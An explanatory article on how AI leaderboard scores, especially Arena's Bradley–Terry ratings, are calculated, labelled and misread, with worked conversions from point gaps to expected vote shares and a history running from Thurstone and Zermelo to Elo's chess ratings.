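# How the Names and Presentation of Leaderboard Scores Shape the Reading of AI Progress

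## What is a leaderboard score, and what does its label add?

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI systems by a score. One of the best known is run by Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, on its "High" reasoning setting, ranked first on Arena's text leaderboard (Arena, 2026). Its rating of 1,527 was 7 points higher than that of the model in second place. The table, headed "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", listed 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes.

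Someone who knew nothing about the site would probably conclude that Gemini 4 Carbon is the best AI model there is, with 1,527 units of something and nine million votes to confirm it. The vote count is the easiest part to correct, since nine million is the total for the whole table. Arena's more detailed version from the middle of the month, which lists votes and margins of error for each model, shows only 4,273 votes for the top model and a score of 1,526, give or take 10. At that stage, a lead of a few points could easily be noise.

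Technology journalists disagree about how much to take from these tables. In *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, 杨 (2026) wrote on the Chinese news site DoNews that Google's sweep of the first three places had redrawn the performance landscape of frontier models. Nine days earlier, when the board was nearly the same, the Chinese technology site IT之家 called that week's 4-point lead a tie in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), its weekly digest of Arena's tables. It warned that the votes reflect users' subjective preferences and do not test absolute ability. Which of these readings the score can support depends on how Arena produces it.

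### From votes to a number

A visitor to the site types a question or request, and two unnamed models answer. The visitor picks the answer they prefer, and the models' names appear only after that, according to Arena's *How It Works*. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the system, lists two more buttons for people who cannot choose: "tie" and "both are bad". It also explains why the site asks for a comparison instead of a mark out of ten. Different people mark differently, and a comparison avoids the need to hold tens of thousands of strangers to one marking scheme, which a website has no practical way to do. Visitors can also choose two models to compare with the names showing, but those votes do not affect the public ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

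A single vote records that one person preferred one answer to another on one prompt, and nobody checks whether the preferred answer was true.

The site then has to turn millions of such records into a table. Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that turns paired comparisons into one fixed strength per competitor. The software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose voters prefer model A to model B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and B to C in 60 of 100. The software will rank A above B and B above C, with about the same gap in strength between each pair. It will also predict that A beats C more than 60 times in 100, even if A and C have never been compared. Arena therefore doesn't need a good sample of votes for each of the 90,951 possible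 pairs among its 427 models.

The score is also relative, based on comparisons with other models rather than a fixed exam. *Text Arena (Coding)*, a short guide to one of Arena's boards by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the score as reflecting a model's match-ups against the others in the pool.

Scores also depend on whether ties are counted. Arena offers a version of its mid-November table that leaves them out. In that version, the top model's score rises from 1,526 to 1,550, while the score of an old OpenAI model ranked in the low 300s falls from 1,276 to 1,187. The gap between them grows from 250 points to 363, although neither the models nor the voters' judgments have changed. Ties are evidence that two models are close, so removing them spreads the scores out. Both versions are legitimate, but a reader who sees "1,526" in a news story can't tell that it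 depends on a choice to count ties.

### The families of score

Ratings like Arena's are one of five kinds of number that commonly appear on AI leaderboards:

- A rating is a number for each model such that the difference between two numbers predicts how often one beats the other.
- A win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins against a stated opponent or set of opponents.
- A percentage correct is the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right.
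- A composite index is one number that its makers compute from results on several benchmarks, or standard tests.
- A human-equivalent score puts a model's result in human terms, such as a rating among human players or the time a person would need for the same task.

One model often has several such scores. When Gemini 4 Carbon came out in October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported a 59 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine evaluations; "1609 Elo" on AA-Briefcase, a test of office-style knowledge work; and 64% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. It also reported a 59 on a different composite, the Coding Agent Index. The model ranked first on the Intelligence Index but second on the Coding Agent Index.

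Arena's own boards produce the same effect. In the week that IT之家 covered, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the text board with 1,526 points and fourth on the board for building websites with 1,768. On the board for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), it ranked third with 16.9%, a measure of net improvement. Each board has its own pool of models and kind of request, so IT之家 tells readers not to compare scores between boards.

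The labels do not always distinguish the families of scores. Arena's help page on its columns (2026) says that each leaderboard ranks models "by how often they are preferred". That fairly describes a win rate, but the column holds ratings, which can rank models differently. For example, a model that wins 60% of its comparisons against weak opponents can have a lower rating than one that wins half of its comparisons against strong opponents.

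### Which arithmetic a score allows

Many of the misreadings described in later sections come from doing arithmetic that a scale does not support. Statisticians distinguish several types of scale. Three matter here, and temperature and length are enough to explain them.

The rank column of a leaderboard is an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the models but not the distances between them. If you number the days of a week 1 to 7 from coldest to warmest, day 5 is warmer than day 4, but the numbers don't show by how much, and the step from 4 to 5 may be tiny while the step from 5 to 6 is large. A model's rank can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Vicuna 13B, a small chatbot from 2023, was 388th in the table that Arena (2026) showed on 18 November and 393rd four days later, because the table had since gained five models, all ranked above it.

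Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which differences have meaning but zero is arbitrary. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same size as a rise from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C, because that ratio depends on where the scale puts zero. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50.

Zero length, by contrast, means no length at all, so two metres is twice as long as one metre, and the ratio stays the same when both are converted to feet. A scale with a true zero like this is called a ratio scale.

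A rating is supposed to work like degrees Celsius, with a zero point set by convention. Chiang and colleagues note that adding the same amount to every model's strength leaves the predictions unchanged. In a technical post, Arena says it multiplies the raw strengths by 400 and adds 1,000 to bring them into the range of chess ratings, a step it calls "purely cosmetic". Subtracting 1,000 from every rating in the November table leaves Gemini 4 Carbon with 527 points and the runner-up with 520. The gap is still 7 points, but the "percentage lead" rises from about 0.5% to about 1.3%, so neither percentage is meaningful. The gap does correspond to an expected share of votes, provided that the statistical model fits.

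A percentage correct has a true zero, so a model with 64% has solved twice as many tasks as one with 32%. This doesn't mean it is twice as capable, since the second half of the tasks may be much harder than the first. Task length in hours, as a measure of time, is also on a ratio scale. Whether a composite index is on one depends on how its makers combined different kinds of results.

### What a reader has to assume

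Three assumptions do most of the work when people read progress off a leaderboard.

The first is that the models have one order. This property is called transitivity: if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the post that launched the site, listed a "unique order" among the desired properties of the ranking system: for any two models, it should be possible to tell which ranks higher or whether they are tied. This is a sensible design goal, but voters might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as in rock-paper-scissors. The software would still assign one strength to each model and rank them, so a ranked list is not evidence that the voters' preferences were transitive.

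Transitivity concerns a single pool of votes, but the order of models also often changes from one kind of task to another. 杨 reports that around the time Google swept the text board, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first on Arena's agent index, Gemini 4 Carbon was fourth, and Gemini 4 Argon, which was second on the text board, was eleventh. Even if both boards were perfectly transitive, anyone calling a model the "best model" would still need to say for which task.

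The second assumption is stationarity, which means that the models, judges and questions stay the same while the data come in. This is not quite true of a live website. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that on 12 May 2026 the site began to count votes from a new source: ordinary chats with one model that turn into a comparison between two. These bring longer and harder prompts and more coding. Arena found and corrected for two biases in the new votes, one in favour of the answer on the left and one in favour of models from the same company as the earlier part of the chat. The new source still shows how the mix of questions behind a score can change. A score fitted to all the votes in one batch gives one figure for the whole period and, as Arena acknowledges in its technical post, does not adapt when the mix changes.

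The third assumption is that scores from old and new tables are on the same scale. In the first leaderboard, from May 2023, Zheng and colleagues had nine models and about 4,700 votes, and Vicuna 13B was on top with 1,169. The 358-point difference between that score and 1,527 is not a reliable measure of three and a half years of progress, because the 2023 score came from a different procedure and a much smaller pool, and the two tables may not have the same zero point. Vicuna 13B is still in the November 2026 table, so a reader can instead compare its current score with Gemini 4 Carbon's, since both come from one calculation.

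A score's definition can change while its name stays the same. Until 30 September 2026, the Steerability score on Arena's agent board measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it. A model that made no mistakes got no credit. Arena then switched to judging every conversation turn it can. This is surely a better measure, but readers cannot compare a Steerability score from August with one from October unless Arena has recalculated the older score.

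### A good estimate with a misleading label

How well a leaderboard score is estimated depends on the number of votes, how the site collects them and how it handles bias. Whether the label is misleading is a separate question, because a label can encourage a reading that even a well-estimated score doesn't support.

More votes narrow a score's margin of error, but they don't make the zero of the scale less arbitrary or the assumption of a single order more accurate. As votes for Gemini 4 Carbon accumulate, its margin should shrink from 10 points towards the 3 that Arena gives to Claude Opus 4.6, which has more than 84,000 votes. Chiang and colleagues point out that, with a suitable method of calculating the margins, the statistics remain valid even if the real pattern of wins does not follow the Bradley–Terry model. The margin then describes the strengths that fit the votes best, even if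 they fit poorly, so a narrow margin is good evidence about the value of the score but little evidence about whether a single order exists.

The top row on 22 November still supports a fairly strong claim, that people who compared answers blind on Arena tended to prefer Gemini 4 Carbon's to those of most other models in the pool. Arena's home page is titled "The Official AI Ranking & LLM Leaderboard" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot). To treat this result as an "official AI ranking", a reader would have to accept that blind preference in everyday chat reflects AI ability in general. Another nine million votes of the same kind would not settle whether it does.

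## What does a gap of so many points mean?

Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead in November 2026 means that it should get about 51% of the votes if visitors to Arena repeatedly compare its answers with the runner-up's. This prediction depends only on the gap, so it would be the same for two models rated 1,127 and 1,120.

### Turning points into votes

Under the Bradley–Terry model, every competitor has a strength, and the chance that voters prefer A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If A's strength is 3 and B's is 1, A should win three comparisons in four. The ratings on a leaderboard are logarithms of these strengths, stretched by a factor of 400. On that scale the formula is

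P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is A's rating minus B's. A gap of zero gives 1/2, and a gap of 400 gives 1/1.1, or about 91%.

| Gap in points | Odds for the higher-rated model | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.04 to 1 | 51% |
| 20 | 1.12 to 1 | 53% |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The expected score is the share of comparisons that the higher-rated model should win, with a tie counting as half a win. For gaps up to about 100 points, it is roughly 50% plus one percentage point for every 7 points of gap. Beyond that, each extra point adds less. The first 100 points raise the expected score by 14 percentage points, while going from 400 to 500 raises it by less than 4.

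Models at opposite ends of a table can be closer than their ranks suggest. *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update*, a December 2023 post by Chiang, Li and colleagues, listed 16 models, from GPT-4 Turbo at 1,217 to a small model from the search company Perplexity at 1,016. Under the Elo formula, the last model should still have won about 24% of the votes against the first.

The scale depends on the base of the logarithm as well as the number 400. *Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024), which proposes a different rating system, defines a model's strength as e^(rating/400), with e (about 2.718) in place of 10. On that scale, a 100-point gap means an expected score of 56%, compared with 64% in the table above. A copy of Arena's older ranking code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, uses base 10. The conversions in this section assume that Arena still does.

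### How the software finds the strengths

Choosing the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, as Arena's software does, is a method called maximum likelihood.

Suppose voters preferred model A to model B in 60 of 100 comparisons. A gap of 70 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 60%, makes that exact sequence of votes about 7.5 times as probable as it would be if the models were equally strong. A gap of 200 points makes the sequence about 500 times less probable than the 70-point gap does. The best estimate is therefore 70 points.

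If A beats B by 60 to 40 and B beats C by the same margin, A's score is about 141 points above C's, which gives A an expected score of 69% against C. If voters comparing A with C choose A only 60 times in 100, no three scores can match all three results, so the software calculates scores that fit them only approximately.

With hundreds of models, the search is the same but covers hundreds of strengths at once. Statisticians call this logistic regression. Chiang, Li and colleagues adopted it for Arena in December 2023, replacing the chess method of updating ratings after each game. The regression uses all the votes together, so their order makes no difference.

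The calculation stops when further changes to the strengths make almost no difference, and the stopping point can affect the decimals. In *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*, a user of the site, eduagarcia, noticed that the published scores for 29 March 2024 did not quite match those produced by Arena's public code. A maintainer found that the data and settings were identical, but the published run had stopped a little early. Even with 511,252 votes in the fit, a stricter stopping rule changed Claude 3 Opus's score from 1254.64 to 1254.40 and the next model's from 1251.88 to 1251.44.

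#### Ties and "both are bad"

The basic formula has no place for ties, so Chiang, Li and colleagues count each one as half a win and half a loss. The code on Hugging Face does this by entering every vote twice. A win for A becomes two wins for A, and a tie becomes one win for each side.

An expected score of 57% is therefore not the same as a 57% chance of an outright win. In 100 comparisons, it could mean 40 wins, 34 ties and 26 losses, or 57 wins and 43 losses with no ties.

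This also helps explain the two versions of Arena's mid-November table. The 250-point gap with ties converts to an expected score of 81%, and the 363-point gap without them to 89%. Both can be right, because the first is a share of all votes, counting each tie as half a win, and the second is a share of only the votes that picked a winner. The two figures would be consistent if about a fifth of comparisons between such models ended in a tie.

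In the older code, a vote for "both are bad" counts as a tie. Two models that voters always reject together would get equal ratings, and so would two models that voters always like equally well. If every model on the site became worse by the same amount, voters might choose "both are bad" far more often, but the ratings would not show the decline.

### Where the zero comes from

Adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change any prediction, a property that Dekoninck and colleagues call shift-invariance. In their example, someone who fits separate ratings for coding and mathematics can raise every coding rating by 40 points without worsening the fit. A model whose coding rating is higher than its mathematics rating is therefore not necessarily better at coding.

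The votes don't determine where the scale's zero is, so the publisher has to choose it. The older Arena code first adds 1,000 to every rating. Then, if the data include a model called llama-13b, it shifts all the ratings equally so that llama-13b scores exactly 800. A model used this way is called an anchor. If llama-13b had a rating of 650 after the first step, for example, every model would gain 150 points.

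An example from Arena, then called LMArena, shows how much this matters. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* announces a free software package that does the leaderboard's calculations, and includes a few lines of code for running it on votes released in July 2025. The code ranks Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first, with a rating of 1,124. That autumn, the same model had a rating of 1,462 on one of the site's leaderboards for a particular category of prompt.

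Most of the 338-point difference probably comes from the two tables' different reference points, though a reader who saw both numbers could take it for a gain the model had made in a few months. The example code sets no anchor, so its 1,000 should lie close to the average of the models in the July data, which included many strong recent ones. A table anchored to a weak model from 2023 would give all of them much higher scores. It is unclear whether the live site still used llama-13b as its anchor in 2025, but any old, weak model would have a similar effect.

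A different zero point would shift every model's score by the same amount, but the shifts were slightly unequal. OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o scored 1,078 in the example and 1,448 on the first category board, which is 370 points higher. On a second LMArena category board, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 340 points higher than in the example, and OpenAI's o3 scored 366 points higher. So around nine-tenths of the difference looks like a common shift. The remaining 30 points or so could come from the kind of prompt, the particular votes or the site's adjustment for style, and they do affect predictions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's expected score against ChatGPT-4o is 57% in the example and 52% on the first category board.

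Boards on a single site can also have different starting points. On LMArena's board for coding assistants, the leading models scored close to 1,000, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1,012 and GPT-4o at 986. Scores there are only relative to the ten or so models on that board, so these were not poor results. Scale AI's *Methodology* describes nearly the same calculation for its leaderboards, including counting ties as half, and calls the results "Elo-scale" rankings. A 1,100 from Scale AI and a 1,100 from Arena use the same kind of unit but have no common starting point.

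### The percentages in the AI Index

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index, an annual report on the state of the field that has expressed gaps on Arena as percentages in recent editions. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* gives the "performance gap" between the first and tenth models as 5.4%, down from 11.9% a year earlier. The gap between the first and second models had fallen from 4.9% to 0.7%.

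The 2025 edition attributes the 11.9% to the previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). The Arena section of that report charts ten models' ratings on an axis from 1,100 to 1,260 but doesn't give the percentage. Someone seems to have calculated it later by dividing the difference between the top and bottom ratings by the bottom one.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* continues the practice. It reports that the top closed-weight model (one whose developer keeps its trained parameters private) leads the top open-weight model by 3.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 is rated 1,503 and GLM-5 is rated 1,454. Later in the same chapter, the report gives the lead as 3.4%. Both percentages can be derived from the 49-point gap, which is 3.3% of the higher rating and 3.4% of the lower.

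That discrepancy is trivial, but the choice of zero can create a large one. In the same report, Anthropic's best model is rated 1,503 and DeepSeek's 1,424, a lead of 5.5%. Subtracting 1,000 from both ratings, which undoes the step that Arena describes as cosmetic, leaves 503 and 424 and raises the lead to 18.6%. Adding about 6,500 points to each original rating would reduce it to 1%. In all three cases, the gap is 79 points and Anthropic's expected score is 61%.

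The figures in the AI Index can easily be converted into a more useful form. The gaps below between first and tenth place are estimates based on the percentages and the range of each edition's chart. The other gaps come from ratings or point differences that Stanford HAI publishes.

| Comparison on Arena | Percentage in the AI Index | Gap in points | Expected score of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
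| First and tenth, early 2024 | 11.9% | about 133 | 68% |
| First and tenth, early 2025 | 5.4% | about 70 | 60% |
| Closed and open, May 2023 | 15.2% | 174 | 73% |
| Closed and open, August 2024 | 0.5% | 7 | 51% |
| Closed and open, February 2025 | 1.7% | 23 | 53% |
| Closed and open, March 2026 | 3.3% or 3.4% | 49 | 57% |
| US and China, March 2026 | 2.7% | 39 | 56% |

Stanford HAI's main conclusions still hold after the conversion. The leading models drew closer together between early 2024 and early 2025, and open models nearly caught up in 2024 before falling back. The percentages slightly exaggerate how much the gap between the leading models narrowed, because they were calculated by dividing by ratings that were rising. The gap fell by 47% in points and by 55% in the printed percentages.

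The percentages are a worse guide to size. A lead of 2.7% sounds negligible, and Stanford HAI concludes that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". In votes, the lead is 56 to 44, which would be a clear margin in a two-person election. Stanford HAI adds that the gap stayed in single digits over the past year, but a single-digit percentage can be a large lead on this scale. A 9% lead over a model rated 1,400 would be 126 points, with an expected score of 67%.

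#### How the figures spread

Stanford HAI's web page *Technical Performance* repeated the 2025 percentages, and its summary for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025), repeated the first-to-tenth figures. The press reported the figures on the day the report was released. Scientific American's *Where AI Is Now* (2025), reprinted from *Nature*, reported that the top model "scored about 12% higher" than the tenth in early 2024 and only 5% higher a year later.

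This is correct arithmetic on the published ratings, but few readers would guess that "12% higher" means winning about two votes out of three, or that a different anchor would have changed the 12. The article also puts these figures close to results from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, on which the American lead over China had shrunk from nearly 20 percentage points to 0.3. A percentage point on MMLU is one question in every hundred, but the Arena percentages have no such meaning, and the article doesn't mention the difference.

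A year later the same thing happened with the new edition. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* reported, in a passage about the United States and China, that Anthropic's leading model held "just a 2.7 percent edge". The "just" comes from stating the lead as a percentage, and it would be harder to write if the same lead were stated as 56 votes in 100.

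Accounts of a report can also misstate the gap itself. Stanford HAI wrote that four companies were within 25 points of each other, and then listed six companies in what it called the top tier. An account of the report by UNU, the United Nations University, put all six within 25 points, but Alibaba was 54 points behind Anthropic and DeepSeek was 79 behind. A 25-point gap means an expected score of 54%, so UNU's version put Anthropic's expected score against DeepSeek at 54% or less, when it was 61%. Readers can at least catch this error by subtracting the ratings. The Decoder had avoided both problems in its coverage of the previous edition. A chart caption in its *AI Index 2025 documents continued growth in AI capabilities and adoption* gave the ratings, 1,385 for the American models and 1,362 for the Chinese, and described the Americans as "just ahead", which fits an expected score of 53%.

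### Round numbers

A claim that some model is the first to pass 1,500 has the same weakness as the percentages, because it depends on where the zero is set. In the March 2026 figures from Stanford HAI, Anthropic was at 1,503, xAI at 1,495 and Google at 1,494. Only Anthropic was above 1,500, although its expected score against xAI was just 51%. All three companies would have been above 1,500 if Arena had set its zero so that every rating was 10 points higher, and none would have been if every rating was 10 points lower. In LMArena's example from July 2025, no rating reaches 1,130.

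The 1,300 mark has already moved in this way, so the date on which AI "passed 1,300" depends on which table one consults. In December 2023, GPT-4 Turbo led the table from Chiang, Li and colleagues with 1,217, and their post gave the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a score of 1,201. By those figures, no model had come near 1,300. But the historical data that Stanford HAI used in 2026 put OpenAI's top model of early 2023 at 1,322. These data adjust for style and were calculated later, so more than the zero may have changed.

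The headline "First model to lead GPT-4 by 200 points" would be meaningful if both ratings came from the same table. It would mean that voters choose the new model over GPT-4 about three times out of four, and changing the scale's anchor wouldn't affect that claim.

### What a gap supports

Within one table, the gap between two models' scores predicts how often voters would prefer one model's answers to the other's, provided that the Bradley–Terry model fits that pair and the prompts and voters stay much the same. A company choosing between the two models in the closed–open comparison of March 2026 can read the 49 points as 57 votes to 43, with ties split. It can weigh that split against the price, which it could not do with "3.3% better". If the open model costs a tenth as much to run, the company may well decide that the difference will not matter to its customers.

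Gaps in the same table can also be compared. A 100-point lead is twice a 50-point lead in the sense that each 50 points multiplies the odds by 1.33. This doesn't mean that the model with the larger lead is twice as far ahead in ability, or that its answers are twice as good.

A gap reflects how often voters preferred one model's answers, not how strongly they preferred them. If a model matches its rival on nine questions out of ten and solves a problem on the tenth that the rival can't, it would win all the votes on the tenth question and half of the rest, for an expected score of 55% and a lead of 35 points. If another model solves no problems that its rival can't, but writes a little more pleasantly, so that voters choose it nine times out of ten, it would lead by about 380 points. The first model would still be the better choice for someone whose work consists of those hard tenth questions.

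## Is a chatbot's score an Elo rating, and why is it called one?

News stories often call Arena's scores "Elo ratings", after Arpad Elo, a physics professor who devised a rating system for American chess players around 1960. The name was strictly correct only from May to December 2023, when Arena updated its ratings using the chess method. Arena then switched to the Bradley–Terry fit, which predicts results with the same formula but calculates the ratings by a different method, one older than Elo's.

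### Paired comparison before Elo

In 1927, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure things that have no natural unit, such as how serious people think a crime is. He assumed that each thing makes an impression whose strength varies from one occasion to the next, following the bell-shaped normal curve. He also assumed that people comparing two things choose whichever makes the stronger impression at the time. The more people agree in ranking A above B, the further apart the average strengths of the two impressions must be.

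The mathematician Ernst Zermelo, known mainly for set theory, came to a similar idea through chess. The English translation of his paper, *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (Zermelo, 2001), begins with the usual tournament of the 1920s, in which every player met every other equally often and players were ranked by wins. Counting wins is less fair when the schedule is uneven. Zermelo instead gave each player a *Spielstärke*, or "playing strength", and estimated it by maximum likelihood, as Arena does now. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) credits him with both the model and the first procedure for calculating the strengths. Researchers were still looking for faster versions of that procedure in July 2026, in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026).

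Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* calls Zermelo's paper "far ahead of its time" and says that the field then saw little work for about 25 years. In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who wanted to compare experimental treatments rather than chess players, independently arrived at the same model, which is now named after them. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes their advice to base any comparison on the logarithms of the strengths, as today's leaderboard ratings do.

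The two lines of work differ mainly in the curve that turns a gap in strength into a probability. Thurstone's uses the normal curve, and Zermelo's uses the similar logistic curve. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, say that the fitted results are usually very similar. They also describe a property of the Bradley–Terry model that turned out to matter for chatbots. If it is known how often each pair of competitors met, the model can be fitted from each competitor's total number of wins, regardless of the order in which the wins came.

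### What Elo claimed for his system

The United States Chess Federation was already using a rating system designed by Kenneth Harkness when it asked Elo to lead a review of its ratings in 1959. In *1982 Badger Chess Interview with Arpad Elo* (Babcock, 1982), Elo recalled that under that system a player could win every game in a weekend tournament and still lose points if the opposition was weak.

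Elo started again by assuming, much as Thurstone had, that a player's performances are normally distributed around an average. To avoid confusion, he kept the look of the old scale, with 2000 for a strong club player and classes 200 points wide. The 400 in today's formula comes from those classes. According to the University at Buffalo course notes *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), a 200-point gap gives the stronger player an expected score of about 76%, close to a convenient 75%, and the formula uses twice that gap.

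Elo first based his formula on the normal curve, but today's leaderboards use a logistic one. Elo also worked out a logistic version in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978), and the book's 1986 edition reports that the American and world chess federations had both adopted it in their computer programs. The two curves agree at a rating difference of 200 points and hardly differ at 400, where the normal curve gives the higher-rated player an expected score of 92% and the logistic curve gives 91%. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) calls the Bradley–Terry model the basis of the Elo system, which is true only of the logistic version.

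Elo's main claim was that rating differences could be converted into expected scores, and he thought it should be tested by whether the predictions came true. Before the 1972 world championship match, Bobby Fischer's rating was 125 points higher than Boris Spassky's. That implied an expected score of 67%, or 13.4 points from the 20 games they went on to play. Fischer scored 12.5, and Elo regarded a miss of that size as ordinary chance.

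He claimed much less for the numbers themselves, writing that the number assigned to any level of skill was arbitrary and that only differences had real significance. In an earlier passage reproduced in ChessBase's *Arpad Emre Elo*, he called ratings "merely a comparison of performances, no more and no less". He compared rating a player to measuring the position of a cork bobbing on rough water with a yardstick on a rope swaying in the wind.

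Elo wanted a rating to mean roughly the same level of skill from one decade to the next, but he thought this would take constant maintenance by the people running the system, and chess players still argue about rating inflation. He also didn't think ratings settled arguments about players from different eras. He told Babcock that nobody could compare Paul Morphy, the great American player of 1857, with a player of 1957, because the later player had a century of extra knowledge to draw on.

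Elo called his invention "The USCF Rating System" or "The International Rating System". Other people called it "The Elo System", and he accepted that name in 1978 only because they had been using it for seventeen years.

### The update after one game

The chess rule adjusts a player's rating according to how far a result differs from the prediction:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

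A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The organisers choose K, which sets how far one result can move a rating. In Elo's book, the American federation uses 32 and the world federation uses 10, because players at international level are more stable and play longer events.

Suppose a player rated 1400 beats a player rated 1500, with K at 32. The 100-point gap gives the weaker player an expected score of 0.36. A win counts as 1, which is 0.64 above the expected score, so the winner gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, and rises to about 1420. The loser drops by the same amount, to about 1480. If the favourite had won, it would have gained only about 12 points, because that result was more expected. A draw would have moved about 4 points from the favourite to the weaker player.

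This rule suits chess for two reasons. First, players improve and later decline, so a result from last month is better evidence of a player's current strength than one from ten years ago, and the rule gives old results less weight as new ones come in. Second, it needs only the two current ratings and the new result. Until 1980, Elo did all the rating calculations for the world federation himself, in the later years on a programmable desk calculator.

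The drawback is that the order of the games affects the ratings. Suppose the same two players, rated 1400 and 1500, meet twice and win one game each. If the 1400 player wins first and then loses, the final ratings are about 1407 and 1493. If that player loses first and then wins, they are about 1410 and 1490. This is reasonable in chess, since the later win may be a sign of improvement. For two chatbots that haven't changed between the games, the difference reflects only the order in which the games were played.

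### How the method came to chatbots

Researchers had used Elo ratings for language models before Arena existed. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) cites examples from 2021 and 2022, and Zheng and colleagues, in the post that launched Arena, cite a paper from Anthropic as a precedent. Their post's title ended "with Elo Ratings", and its first table had a column headed "Elo Rating". They wanted a system that could cover many models even without enough votes for every pair, and that could place a new model after relatively few comparisons, and the chess rule does both. They also found that the ratings predicted the actual results between pairs of models fairly well.

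But the ratings moved around a lot. In their December 2023 post, Chiang, Li and colleagues describe trying to find a value of K that would keep the table steady while letting strong new models climb quickly. They eventually ran the calculation on 1,000 random orderings of the same votes and combined the results. This was already different from chess, where a player's games are rated in the order they were played. The combined scores were stable, but the margins of error calculated from the same runs were too wide.

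The December post replaced this procedure with a Bradley–Terry fit for two reasons. First, Arena has the full record of votes for every model in one place, so it doesn't need a rule designed for results that arrive gradually from around the world. Second, most models are static. Their trained parameters are fixed, so they don't improve with practice, and there is no reason to give their recent votes more weight.

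The operators were less sure about models that companies run on their own servers, which can change without notice. Arena had been pooling its votes for GPT-4, although the service had automatically switched from OpenAI's March version to its June version on 27 June 2023. When the operators separated the two, the older version scored about 49 points higher, which gave it an expected score of 57% against the newer one. They suggested three explanations. The site's users might have changed around July, the older version might have had an advantage because it had never been compared with the newer models, or people might really have preferred it. The operators put the old version back online, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

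When Arena changed methods, it gave up the ability to track a model that changes under the same name. If both versions of GPT-4 had shared one entry, the chess rule would have gradually moved its score from the first version's level towards the second's. A Bradley–Terry fit would have given them one blended score, which might have described neither version. The fit therefore works well only if the operators know when a model has changed and give the new version its own entry.

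Chiang, Li and colleagues found that the two methods gave very similar average ratings and almost the same rankings, but that the new margins of error better reflected how much was known about each model. The main column was still headed "Arena Elo Rating".

Elo might not have objected, because his book also contains a batch method, for groups of players who have results but no ratings. Everyone starts with the same number. The calculation then estimates each player's rating from their percentage score and their opponents' average rating, and repeats this with the new ratings until they stop changing. This method produced the first international rating list. Elo also demonstrated it on 342 games that nine masters played between 1846 and 1862, and Morphy finished 143 points ahead of the next player. Arena's current calculation is more like this batch method than the update after a game.

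### Which faults the change removed

Boubdir and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Cohere's research lab, tested how much a chatbot's Elo rating depends on the order of the comparisons and on K. In their simulations, two models started at a rating of 1400 and played 1,000 games, and one had a fixed chance of winning each game. The researchers then reshuffled the results into as many as 10,000 orders.

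The better model's lead was stable when it had a 60% chance of winning, but when the chance was close to 50%, the two ratings kept crossing, and a single ordering of the matches could leave the weaker model on top. Larger values of K made this worse. Averaging over at least 100 orderings mostly solved the problem. The researchers recommend that minimum, and Arena was already using 1,000.

The same pattern appeared in human judgments of answers to 400 prompts. One model from Google's Flan family beat a smaller one by 64% to 36% and ranked higher whatever the settings. Two versions of Dolly, an open model from the company Databricks, were nearly tied at 51% to 49%. Their order was unstable when the calculation used a single sequence of votes, but became stable with 100 orderings and a fairly small K.

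Shuffling could not correct for a bad choice of K. In one simulation, model A had a 75% chance of beating B, and B had a 75% chance of beating C. Those odds imply a gap of about 382 points between A and C. Averaged over 100 orderings, the gap was 376 points with K at 16 but only 267 with K at 1, because the ratings had moved too slowly from their common starting point. In another simulation, A was slightly better than B, and B was much better than C. A finished 7 points ahead of B with K at 16, but with K at 1, B finished 20 points ahead of A, apparently because B had gained so much from beating C.

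The Bradley–Terry fit has none of these faults. It has no K, and its result doesn't depend on the order of the votes or the starting values. In the last example, A played only B, so the fit would rank A first if A had won more than half of their games.

No method of calculation can correct for luck in the votes. A model with a 51% chance of winning each comparison will still lose more often than it wins in about a quarter of all runs of 1,000 comparisons, and the right order can't be recovered from those results alone.

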